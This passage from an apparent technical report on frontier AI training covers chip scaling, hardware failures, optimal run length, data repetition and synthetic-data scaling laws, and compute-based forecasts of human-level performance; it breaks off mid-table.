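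These are Nvidia's measurements of its own product, and they cover arithmetic speed, which does not show whether larger batches waste text. MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks from the industry group MLCommons, offers a broader comparison because several companies submit training times for the same tasks. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA skaliert bis 10.240 GPUs und Google hält Schritt* reports the results of version 6.1, which also uses a DeepSeek-V3 task. With Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, going from 256 chips to 1,024 made training 3.9 times as fast, almost the ideal factor of four. With GB300s, a 25 per cent increase from 8,192 chips to 10,240 cut the time by only 10 per cent, compared with an ideal cut of 20 per cent.

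The extra chips brought only half the ideal time saving, at a scale far below that of the largest sites. Colossus 2 has about 550,000 GB200 and GB300 chips, according to Hardwareluxx, more than 50 times as many as the largest entry. However, a benchmark task is much shorter than a real run, and a run on more text could probably use larger batches. Extra chips helped much less in the same round's post-training task. More chips may therefore shorten pre-training without much shortening the week or more of post-training that follows.

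### When chips fail

All the chips have to finish a step before the next can begin, so one broken chip or cable can stop the whole run. The developers then replace or bypass the faulty part, load the last saved copy of the model and repeat the steps since it was saved. When Meta trained OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, the team could not train for more than a day or two without a failure that people had to find and fix, according to the Meta logbook cited in *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022).

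Meta did better with Llama 3.1 405B on a much larger cluster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, about one every three hours. Hardware problems caused most of them. Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training because it had automated most of the recovery.

Failures become more frequent with every chip added. At Llama 3's rate per chip, a run on all 550,000 chips of Colossus 2 would be interrupted every five or six minutes. If each interruption stopped the run for ten minutes, training would make no progress. A run of that size would need spare chips, very frequent saving, and software that lets the rest of the cluster keep training when a part fails. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the problem to be difficult at a million chips but probably manageable.

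### Why runs last for months

Developers let runs go on for months for a reason separate from these limits. With a fixed number of chips, a run three times as long does three times the computation, which the developer can use to train a better model. Extending a run must stop being worthwhile at some point, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. Sevilla and colleagues calculated when that happens.

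Suppose a company has a fixed budget and wants to finish by date T. If it buys its chips and starts at date S, the run lasts T − S. The computation that a dollar buys per year grows exponentially at a rate g, so the whole run gets:

F = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

H₀ is the initial computation per dollar per year. Waiting one more day improves the chips by a fraction g/365 but shortens the run by a day. The best time to start is when the gain from better chips equals the loss from a shorter run. Setting the derivative with respect to the start time S to zero gives g(T − S) = 1, so the best run length, T − S, is 1/g years.

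In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues estimated that better hardware alone gave g = 0.281 a year, which made the best length for a run about 3.6 years. Better algorithms added 0.541 to g and shortened the best length to 1.2 years. Growing budgets gave another reason to wait, and with all three the best length was 6.5 months. But a company that can add new chips during a run does not have to wait for the money, so growing budgets matter much less. In that case the best length with better algorithms is 10.2 months, a figure Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026.

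Epoch AI has since updated the estimate, assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. The corresponding rates, ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 1.35 = 0.30, add up to 1.40, so the best length for a run is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. The 90 per cent interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty comes from algorithms, where the estimates range from twofold to sixfold a year. At twofold, the best length would be a year. If much of the measured progress comes from larger runs and not from time passing, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues, a developer gains less by waiting and the best length is longer.

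The same formula shows how much a shorter run gives up. With Epoch AI's rates, the same budget and the same finishing date, the useful computation, counting better algorithms, would be:

| Length of run | Useful computation, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 26% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A four-week run would need nearly four times the budget to match a run of the best length, 8.6 months. The length hardly matters between six months and a year, so a company has little reason to aim for exactly 8.6 months.

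### Whether developers plan this way

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post from a 2023 mentorship programme run by Epoch AI and the Harvard AI Safety Team, tested the 2022 version of the argument on 95 past runs. The longest took six months, which exceeded only the tightest upper limit, by then revised to 5.4 months. But the developers did not seem to be making the trade-off the argument describes. Their chips were on average 2.54 years old and gave about half the computation per dollar of the best available. In nearly every year, longer runs did not use worse chips than shorter ones. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said they could not predict progress well enough to plan around it.

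The post also disputes two of the argument's assumptions. New chips come out every year or two, so a company that delays by a month usually buys the same ones. And the argument assumes that a single run must cover the full cost of the chips, although the company can use them for something else afterwards. A company that already has a use for a large cluster can therefore give it to one run for four weeks without paying four times as much. A company that rents has even more reason to wait and then use many chips briefly, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge.

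Sevilla and colleagues had partly answered the main objection in advance. They argued that the limit would apply to the leading models even if no developer had calculated or planned for the best length. Many companies start runs at different times and train for different lengths, and in any quarter the company that releases the model trained with the most computation will tend to be the one whose run was closest to the best length. Epoch AI also expects that sudden jumps in hardware would not change the result much.

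The test does not settle this, because most of its runs were far from the frontier. Even its separate check on larger runs included everything above 10²⁰ FLOP, about a three-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3. The test is good evidence that ordinary developers do not plan their runs this way, but weak evidence about the few companies with the largest models. But the leading runs of the time were much shorter than the supposed best length, so competition had not pushed developers towards it either. The argument is more useful for setting an upper limit on the length of runs than for explaining how long they actually last.

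Leading runs have been getting closer to that limit. Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year (90 per cent interval 1.3 to 1.5) across 38 models released since 2020, each among the five largest by computation at its release. If the trend continues, runs will reach the best length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Working backwards from May 2027 gives a run length of a little over three months for mid-2024, when Llama 3.1 405B had just taken about 80 days to train, and roughly seven months for late 2026. Nobody outside the leading companies can check the figure for late 2026.

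Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. When developers stop lengthening runs, they will have to add chips faster to sustain that growth, and the batch size and the links between chips will then matter more.

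## What can be done when the text runs short

The largest published training sets hold only about half of the 70 trillion tokens that a four-week run could use. The gap will probably widen. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by 3 per cent a year, while the computation spent on pre-training grows about fourfold. A developer with more computation than text can train on the same text several times, change the training method so that the model learns more from each token, or have models write more text.

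### Training on the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of how repeating text affects training. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on parts of C4. In one set of runs, they fixed the model's size and the total number of tokens, and varied how much of the text was new. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion different tokens. In a separate test on 19 language tasks, scores also held steady up to about four passes and then began to fall.

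To describe these results, they replaced D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. When R is small, D′ is close to U × (1 + R), so a repeated token is worth almost as much as a new one. As R grows, D′ approaches U × (1 + R*), so repetition can't make a text worth more than about 16 times its size in new text. Four passes are worth about 3.7 times the text's size, and 16 passes about 10.5 times.

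Muennighoff and colleagues also tried filling the gap with code. They found that Python could make up half of the training tokens without lowering scores on language tasks. They suggest doubling the data by adding code and then making four passes over it, which gives eight times as many training tokens. This would help less today, because large training sets such as Microsoft's already include code.

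The formula wrongly assumes that more repetition can never raise the loss. Repetition did raise the loss in some of the researchers' own runs, including one with 44 passes over the data, and they left most of those runs out when they fitted the formula.

### Overfitting and how to limit it

A model overfits when it memorises particular passages instead of learning patterns that also occur elsewhere, and its loss on new text then rises. More passes and more parameters both make memorising easier. Kim and colleagues studied an extreme case, with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. With the usual training settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of passes for each.

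They found that much stronger weight decay prevents this. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if training repeatedly pushes it in the same direction. This favors patterns that recur in the text over the details of a single passage. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the best setting for the largest models was about 30 times higher. With this change, performance kept improving as models got larger. The fitted curve approaches a loss of 3.43 nats for an infinitely large model, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained in the usual way.

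Kim and colleagues got better results by training several models on the same text, each with different starting parameters and a different order of passages, and averaging their predictions. They estimate that infinitely many infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17 nats, which the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match. The five models they actually trained, with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well together as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text.

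These savings in text require far more computation. If each of the five models made 16 passes through the text, in line with the paper's rule of thumb, training them took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 11,000 times what a compute-optimal model for 200 million tokens would need. A four-week run on the largest data centre has only about 5.5 times the computation of a compute-optimal run on 30 trillion tokens, so its developer could use stronger weight decay but not the full method.

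Another method, which takes less computation, is to hide part of the text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained each model to predict the next token both in the original passage and in a copy with random tokens hidden. The missing tokens make a memorised passage harder to recite. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of text, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317, on top of the gain from strong weight decay. They estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text, but it takes roughly twice the computation per step.

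The same experiments cast doubt on earlier signs that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens, learn more from repeated text than ordinary models do. The two kinds performed about equally once Xu and colleagues trained both with strong weight decay.

### Larger models or more passes

Xu and colleagues also found that larger models lose more when text is scarce. The Chinchilla law can't describe this, because it adds the loss from limited size and the loss from limited text separately. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, dealt with the problem by adding a penalty for overfitting:

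penalty = P × R × N/U

The Chinchilla part of their formula counts every repeated token as if it were new, and the penalty then raises the predicted loss to account for the harm done by repetition. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. They fitted the formula to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 passes. With its single new constant, it explains 95 per cent of the variation in loss among their runs with repeated text, compared with 58 per cent for the effective-text formula refitted to the same runs. A version with four constants fits even better, and in it each further pass does more harm than the one before.

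Beyond a certain amount of computation, therefore, a developer should stop adding passes and train a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula recommends a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes. The new formula recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model's loss was about 0.09 nats lower.

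Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to add passes faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants that Muennighoff's team used in the Chinchilla law. The team took them from DeepMind's runs, but they fitted its own single-pass runs poorly, and refitting them reverses the advice. However, Muennighoff's team also tested its advice directly on 25 billion unique tokens, and a model 27 per cent smaller than the Chinchilla law recommended had a lower loss than one of the recommended size. The question is still open, because this was only one comparison but it used 50 times as much text as the largest of Lovelace and colleagues' tests.

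The best number of passes can change even over a small range of model sizes. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) mixed 100 million tokens of specialised text with ordinary web text in a fixed proportion. On mathematical and scientific text, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with 8. A model with 520 million parameters did better with 8 in all twelve pairs of runs, by about 0.5 nats and with half the training. They mention another study in which slightly more repetition worked best for larger models, but there the amount of training grew in proportion to the model. Their own larger model had five parameters for every token of specialised text, far more than any frontier model has.

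### From small models to a frontier run

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, combined the case where computation is the limit and the case where text is the limit in one law. With no repetition it is the Chinchilla law, and with endless repetition it gives the lowest loss that a fixed text allows. They kept Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for effective text but let R* depend on the model and the text:

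R* = e^10.93 × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, R* is about 4, so repeating the text can make it worth at most five times its size. The limit falls as models grow. By extrapolation, Qin and colleagues recommend four passes only for models of around 3 billion parameters at about the same ratio of tokens to parameters, and fewer for larger ones.

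All these experiments are tiny beside a frontier run:

| Study | Parameters in the largest model | Most different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | at least 178 billion |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 1 billion (5 billion in tests) | 6 billion |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 400 million |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million | 30 billion |
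| DeepSeek V4 Pro, for comparison | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active) | up to 33 trillion |

The difference in scale matters because the formulas give very different results for a frontier run. Suppose a company has 30 trillion unique tokens and uses its four weeks to train a dense model with 3.5 trillion parameters on 70 trillion tokens, which is 2.3 passes. Those passes are worth 68 trillion new tokens by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, but only 35 trillion by Qin and colleagues' formula.

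Lovelace and colleagues' penalty gives a still wider range. The Chinchilla law with its corrected constants predicts that 40 trillion more tokens would lower the loss by about 0.0065 nats if they were all new. For repeated tokens, the simple penalty adds 0.0036 nats to the loss, while the four-constant version adds 0.12, about 18 times the reduction expected from new tokens. If the company used strong weight decay, the four-constant version would add only 0.00006 nats.

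The estimate of 0.12 is hard to believe. Nearly all of it comes from extending the formula's exponents to a model thousands of times larger than those in the experiments. At the experiments' own sizes, with the same number of parameters per token, the formula gives a penalty below 0.001 nats for 2.3 passes. The four-constant formula also conflicts with the results for Meta's Galactica, a model with 120 billion parameters that made 4.25 passes through about 106 billion tokens of scientific text. It gives a penalty of about 0.7 nats for this run, yet Muennighoff and colleagues report that Galactica's loss on held-out text kept falling throughout training. Two to four passes therefore look safe for a large model, though nobody has published a test on trillions of tokens.

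Qin and colleagues' lower estimate is harder to dismiss, since it predicts wasted computation rather than a rising loss. If it is correct, the 34-day run of a 49-billion-parameter model over 400 trillion tokens was a poor plan. For a dense model of that size, four passes through 100 trillion tokens would be worth only about as much as one pass through 109 trillion tokens of new text, so the nine-day run with a single pass would be nearly as good.

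### Text written by models

Developers can add synthetic data instead of repeating the same text. The simplest method is to have a model rewrite existing pages, for example as questions and answers or as tables. The new model is trained on the same facts in different words, so memorising the wording no longer helps. Qin and colleagues cite one study in which rewritten pages made pre-training about three times as fast, and another with gains of five to ten times when about 30 per cent of the text was rewritten.

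Qin and colleagues directly measured whether rewriting pages can make up for missing text, which is a separate question from whether it speeds up training. They had a model with 1.7 billion parameters write up to 16 versions of each page. At 20 tokens per parameter, rewriting beat repeating the original text for models below about 50 million parameters, but repetition was better above about 190 million. By extrapolation, rewriting becomes ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more and plenty of text. This may be too pessimistic because the rewriting model was small, and a stronger one could add knowledge of its own. The team also measured loss on ordinary documents, which may understate the benefit of rewrites that don't resemble them, such as tables and lists of questions.

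Developers can also generate problems whose answers software can check. A model writes many solutions to a problem in mathematics or programming, and the developer keeps only those that give the right answer or pass the tests. The remaining solutions are better than the model's average because the check adds information the model didn't have. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) learned from about 100 million theorems and proofs that software had generated, without human proofs, and solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. No comparable check exists for most other writing, such as history or advice.

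A third source is distillation, in which a weaker model learns to imitate the output of a stronger one. The company with the best model has no stronger one to copy, but it can use a group of its own models as the teacher. Kim and colleagues had eight models of 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original text. The new model kept 83 per cent of the group's advantage over the best single model. A new model with only one teacher, of its own size, also did better than that teacher.

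That result seems to conflict with the evidence on model collapse, which happens mainly because rare things disappear from machine-written text. Suppose a phrase occurs once in a million words of human writing, and a model reproduces that frequency exactly. A sample of a million words from the model has a 37 per cent chance of not containing the phrase. If the phrase is missing, a second model trained only on that sample has no example of it to learn from and can't reproduce it. Over many generations of models, unusual facts and styles disappear first, and the text becomes increasingly uniform.

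Shumailov and colleagues showed this with real language models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained each model on the previous one's output, and the results got worse with each generation. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models degraded when each generation's output replaced the earlier text, but not when it was added to that text. This fits the result of Kim and colleagues, who mixed the teacher's output with the original text. Collapse is therefore mainly a danger for a developer that discards its human text and trains on unfiltered output for several generations, and the risk is much lower for one that adds a single round of rewriting to an archive of human pages.

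For Trinity Large, Arcee AI used more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, nearly half of the total. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, a third of the computation needed to train on it. A rewriting model with 10 billion active parameters would need about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to generate 8 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the computation used to train Trinity Large. Developers can therefore produce large amounts of synthetic text with much less computation than training requires, and a model trained partly on that text can work. How much human text it replaced is unknown, because measuring that would require training a second model without the synthetic text.

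### How much text a four-week run would have

Repetition is easier to put a number on than synthetic text. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the effective-text formula to their own runs, they got 7.75 for R* instead of 15, which lowers the value of four passes from 3.7 to 3.5 times the text. With the lower factor and the central estimate of usable text on the indexed web:

100 trillion × 3.5 = 350 trillion tokens

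This is five times the 70 trillion that the four-week run can use, so a company that had collected all the usable text would not finish one pass through it in that time.

The margin is smaller for a company that has only as much text as Microsoft:

30 trillion × 3.5 = 105 trillion tokens

The low estimate for the indexed web is 130 trillion tokens. If a fifth of that is usable, the stock is 26 trillion tokens. Training on it four times is equivalent to training once on 91 trillion tokens of new text, which is still above 70 trillion.

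If Qin and colleagues are right about large models, however, training the 3.5-trillion-parameter model repeatedly on 30 trillion tokens could never be better than training it on about 35 trillion new ones. By the Chinchilla law, having 35 trillion new tokens instead of 70 trillion would raise the model's loss by about 0.005 nats. With 70 trillion, its loss would be about 0.039 nats above that of a perfect predictor, so the shortage would make this gap about an eighth larger.

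## Predicting how much training would match people

According to the Chinchilla law, a four-week run on the largest data centre would produce a model whose loss is about 0.04 nats above that of a perfect predictor. Nobody can tell from this figure whether the model could do a chemist's or a clerk's job, so forecasters need a way to compare it with people. Since 2020 they have tried using how well people predict text, how they score on tests, how well they recognise machine-written text, and how much computation their brains do.

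### People as predictors of text

The most direct approach is to find out how well people predict text, then calculate how much training a model would need to match them. Gwern tried this in 2020. GPT-3's loss on web text was 1.73 nats per token, and Gwern assumed that people would score about half that. According to the trend that Brown and colleagues had fitted to their models, halving the loss would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation, or 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

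The trend has no floor, so it implies that enough computation could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, GPT-3's loss would be about 2.01 nats, of which 1.82 comes from the unpredictability of the text, so no amount of computation could halve it. The two laws' figures are not directly comparable because the laws describe different collections of text. The human score was also a guess. At four characters per token, GPT-3's 1.73 nats per token equals about 0.62 bits per character, which is already better than the 0.7 Gwern had estimated for people on other text. Participants in the 2020 discussion could therefore argue either that GPT-3 was far below human level or that it had already passed it.

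One estimate circulating at the time put human perplexity at 12, meaning that people were as uncertain as someone choosing among 12 equally likely words, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* traces this figure to a 2017 study in which people rated how human sentences seemed, rather than predicting words. The researchers fitted a curve relating the ratings of a few early models to their perplexity, then extended it far beyond the best of those models to estimate human perplexity. GPT-3's score also came from a different collection of text.

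The 2022 experiments replaced this guesswork with measurements. In the first, 60 people read passages of web text and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer after every guess. They were right 29 per cent of the time over 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time. Even a model with only 125 million parameters was more accurate than every participant. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens scored between 26 and 32 per cent, so practice made little difference. Part of the gap may come from people's unfamiliarity with tokens, because it narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

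The second experiment estimated people's loss. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, so the researchers showed people the real next token and one proposed by GPT-2-small, and asked how likely each was relative to the other. The loss calculated from 1,640 such comparisons was worse than that of GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters. This result is weaker than the first because it covers only 120 passages, participants could choose from only eleven probabilities, and some found the scoring confusing. People may also know which word is more likely without being able to judge how much more likely it is. But the first experiment did not ask for probabilities, and its result supports the same conclusion.

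Training a model like the smallest of Brown and colleagues' eight, with 125 million parameters, on 300 billion tokens takes 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One H100 could do that in a week. By this standard, reaching human level required about one three-billionth of the computation Gwern had calculated.

In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) attribute the models' advantage to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. A model with that much training can complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", which many readers have never learned or have forgotten. It can also look back at the exact wording of a passage thousands of words earlier. When a text repeats a passage, models, unlike people, predict the second copy almost perfectly.

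People read predictable words faster, so researchers can check whether the words a model predicts well are the ones people read quickly. Oh and Linzen also write that until about 2022, models that predicted text better matched reading times better, but among the larger models since then, better prediction has gone with a worse match. A lower loss therefore no longer means a model is getting closer to a human reader.

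### Extrapolating test scores

Test scores are closer to what people want from a model. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) used the benchmark scores that Brown and colleagues had published for their eight models. Benchmarks are sets of test questions with known answers, and he grouped them into eleven categories, such as translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension. He rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as 0 and the best achievable result as 1. Where a human score existed, he assumed the best achievable result was about 5 per cent higher.

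He then plotted the scores against each model's loss rather than its size. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed under the rules of the time, so the small models were unusually good for their size. A plot against size would therefore have understated the gain from a larger model. Finnveden extended the plot with straight lines and with S-shaped curves that flatten near the maximum score. For each future loss, he used the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues to find how many parameters and tokens were needed, then used the 6ND rule to calculate the computation.

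Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's training computation, or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He thought models would more likely than not reach those scores with 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's computation, which is 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Better algorithms might reduce the computation needed by a factor of about ten.

The estimate also depends on the test. Finnveden estimated that a model would need about 10²⁷ FLOP of training to make as few errors as paid crowd workers on the benchmarks most like next-word prediction. For LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, the estimate was 10³⁰ FLOP if progress slowed to the rate at which GPT-3's general prediction loss was falling.

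The method assumes that loss predicts test scores, and that test scores represent human ability. The second assumption is weaker. Finnveden expected a model with near-perfect scores to remain much worse than people at many important tasks. He thought it could handle customer service, scheduling and copy-editing, but probably not most economic activity. A human score can also be a low standard, because people often disagree about ambiguous questions and get marked wrong for it. Google's T5 was trained with about an eighth of GPT-3's computation. After extra training on examples from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it had already come close to the human score on those tests, but nobody thought it could replace the people who took them.

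Finnveden added Google's PaLM to the graphs in 2022, and PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in 2023. By then he had switched to the Chinchilla law, under which reaching a given loss takes less computation. For GPT-4's training he used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI had published comparable GPT-4 scores on only four of the benchmarks. GPT-4 did better than predicted on school science questions, and worse on a test of what pronouns refer to and a test combining reading with arithmetic. Its average was on the trend, though Finnveden had expected it to be higher because GPT-4 also benefited from three years of better methods. He now thought that reaching 90 per cent of the maximum would take about ten times as much computation, and 95 per cent about 1,000 times as much. Counted from GPT-4, those are 2 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

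Epoch AI's later study, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, tested how accurately such curves predict performance. Predictions for models with ten times as much computation were wrong by 6 percentage points on average. They were poor when all the available models were near the bottom of the curve, because a sharp rise is hard to predict from low scores. For BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks, Epoch AI set human level at 80 per cent and predicted that models would reach it at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90 per cent chance by 5 × 10²⁶.

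### How much text a judge needs

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to interpret the loss itself, called the Direct Approach. They ask how much of a model's output an expert judge would have to read before recognising that a person did not write it. If the judge cannot recognise the model's scientific papers even after reading them in full, the model must be able to do whatever good papers require. The method depends on how well people can tell a model's text from a person's, not on how well they predict tokens, as Barnett explained to a reader who raised that objection.

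Suppose the judge starts at even odds. For each token, an ideal judge would divide its probability in human writing by the probability the model gives it, and multiply the odds by the result. With human text, the logarithm of the odds then grows on average by L − E per token, where L is the model's loss and E is the loss of a perfect predictor. The judge stops at 90 per cent confidence, when the odds are 9 to 1 one way or the other. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2. A judge who is right nine times in ten has therefore gathered on average 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76 by the time of stopping, which gives:

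tokens needed = s × 1.76/(L − E)

The slowdown factor, s, is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a median of 53, from a poll of its own staff. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, GPT-3's loss is 0.19 nats above E, so an ideal judge would recognise its text as machine-written after about 9 tokens, and a human judge after about 490. The model from the four-week run, with a loss 0.039 nats above E, would pass for human for about 2,400 tokens, or 1,800 words.

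*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* points out that halving the distance between a model's loss and E doubles the text the judge needs to tell the model from a person. The exponents in the Chinchilla law are small, so each such doubling takes about 50 times the computation.

Epoch AI used scientific papers as its standard because automated research would probably transform the economy. The average paper has about 5,600 tokens. With a slowdown factor of 53 and the corrected constants, a model would need 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP to match human writing over that length. But Epoch AI estimates that the necessary length is between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000. At the midpoint, the loss must be within 0.0044 nats of E, which takes 3 × 10³² FLOP and 22,000 trillion tokens, about seven times the estimated text of the whole web.

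The original Chinchilla constants, the only ones available in 2023, give a figure hundreds of times higher, close to 10³⁵ FLOP. Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023) gives a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP and a "reasonable hard upper bound" of 10⁴⁰, both for 2022 algorithms. Barnett thought the method would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting.

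These figures are upper bounds because a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person. A program can play Go better than any human and still make moves that reveal it is a program. To pass as human, a language model would have to reproduce people's spelling habits and typical mistakes, which would not make it a better scientist. Developers who aim for competence directly may need much less computation. Epoch AI adjusts for this by keeping only five-sevenths of the orders of magnitude between 10²⁵ and the original estimate, so an estimate of 10³² becomes 10³⁰.

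The slowdown factor is the method's weakest input. Epoch AI's staff put it between about 10 and 290, with a 15 per cent chance that it is lower and the same chance that it is higher. The estimated training computation differs by a factor of more than a hundred million between the ends of that range. The method also relies on a scaling law that predicts loss, which measures how improbable human text is according to the model. A judge reading the model's text relies instead on how improbable its sentences would be from a person, which the scaling law does not predict. A model with a very low loss could still occasionally write something no person would, and one such sentence might be enough for the judge to identify it.

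Even the upper bound could be wrong if E is not the true unpredictability of text. Rounding the fitted value to two decimal places can introduce an error of up to 0.005 nats, which is more than the distance of 0.0044. One reader of Barnett's post also objected that developers may already have used nearly all the scientific papers they can get, so more web text could keep lowering the loss without making a model better at science.

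### The computation in a human lifetime

The remaining approach ignores loss and starts from the one system known to have human-level intelligence. In a 2020 draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation a brain does between birth and adulthood. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, summarises the steps. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on a signal about once a second, which is worth roughly one FLOP. Growing up takes about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds:

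10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra's central estimate of the computation in a human lifetime, about 10²⁴ FLOP, is only about three times what GPT-3's training took. She called the estimate the lifetime anchor. It drew on a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the brain, so a lifetime could be anything from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra then multiplied the result by about 1,000, reasoning that human inventions usually work less efficiently than their counterparts in nature, which raised the central estimate to 10²⁷ FLOP.

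Cotra still gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast. She gave 65 per cent to estimates for a neural network that does as much computation per second as a brain. Existing scaling laws implied that training it would take 10³⁰, 10³³ or 10³⁶ FLOP, depending on how long it has to act before anyone can tell whether it has acted well. She also considered the computation done by all animals with nerve cells over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

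*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021) quotes her two reasons. One was that neural networks already needed far more data than a person takes in. To match people within a lifetime's computation, a network would have to be much smaller than she thought likely, and learn from tasks that show within seconds whether it has done well. The other was that nobody had done it, though many companies could have afforded to try. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019, and even with the factor of 1,000 there was a good chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough. Alexander adds that evolution has already shaped children's brains for what they will have to learn.

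Byrnes disagrees with both of Cotra's reasons, but only under assumptions he adopts for the sake of argument. He supposes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from today's neural networks, and that people could understand this algorithm but have not yet discovered it. In that case, the scaling laws for neural networks can't be used to predict how much data the algorithm needs. It also doesn't matter that no company has trained such a system, because nobody can run an algorithm that hasn't been discovered.

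Byrnes also rejects the factor of 1,000. Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into computer operations, so a further penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. The factor might even be below 1, because a programmer who understands what a circuit does doesn't need to simulate its cells. Byrnes gives the example of a ring of 30 nerve cells that produces a regular rhythm, which a program can replace with one line that computes a sine wave. He thinks there is at least a 25 per cent chance that, given the algorithm, training would cost less than $10 million. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, with 10²³ FLOP in 14 days. At that speed, 10²⁴ FLOP would take 140 days.

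This is an argument for a new algorithm, and it doesn't support the idea that a language model reaches human level at 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute-optimal language model with that much computation would have about 90 billion parameters and train on 1.8 trillion tokens. It would read more than 10,000 times as many words as a 12-year-old has encountered. The brain does far more computation per word, much of it for sight, sound and movement, and the lifetime calculation doesn't imply that the two uses of 10²⁴ FLOP produce similar abilities.

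### The estimates in days

At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents do 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and 1.5 million do 5.2 × 10²⁵. Dividing each estimate by these speeds gives:

| Method | Standard | FLOP | On 100,000 chips | On 1.5 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | More accurate than the people tested | 2 × 10²⁰ | 5 seconds | under a second |
| Next-word prediction | Half of GPT-3's loss | 7 × 10²⁹ | 550 years | 37 years |
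| Benchmarks | BIG-Bench Hard, central estimate | 6 × 10²⁵ | 17 days | 28 hours |
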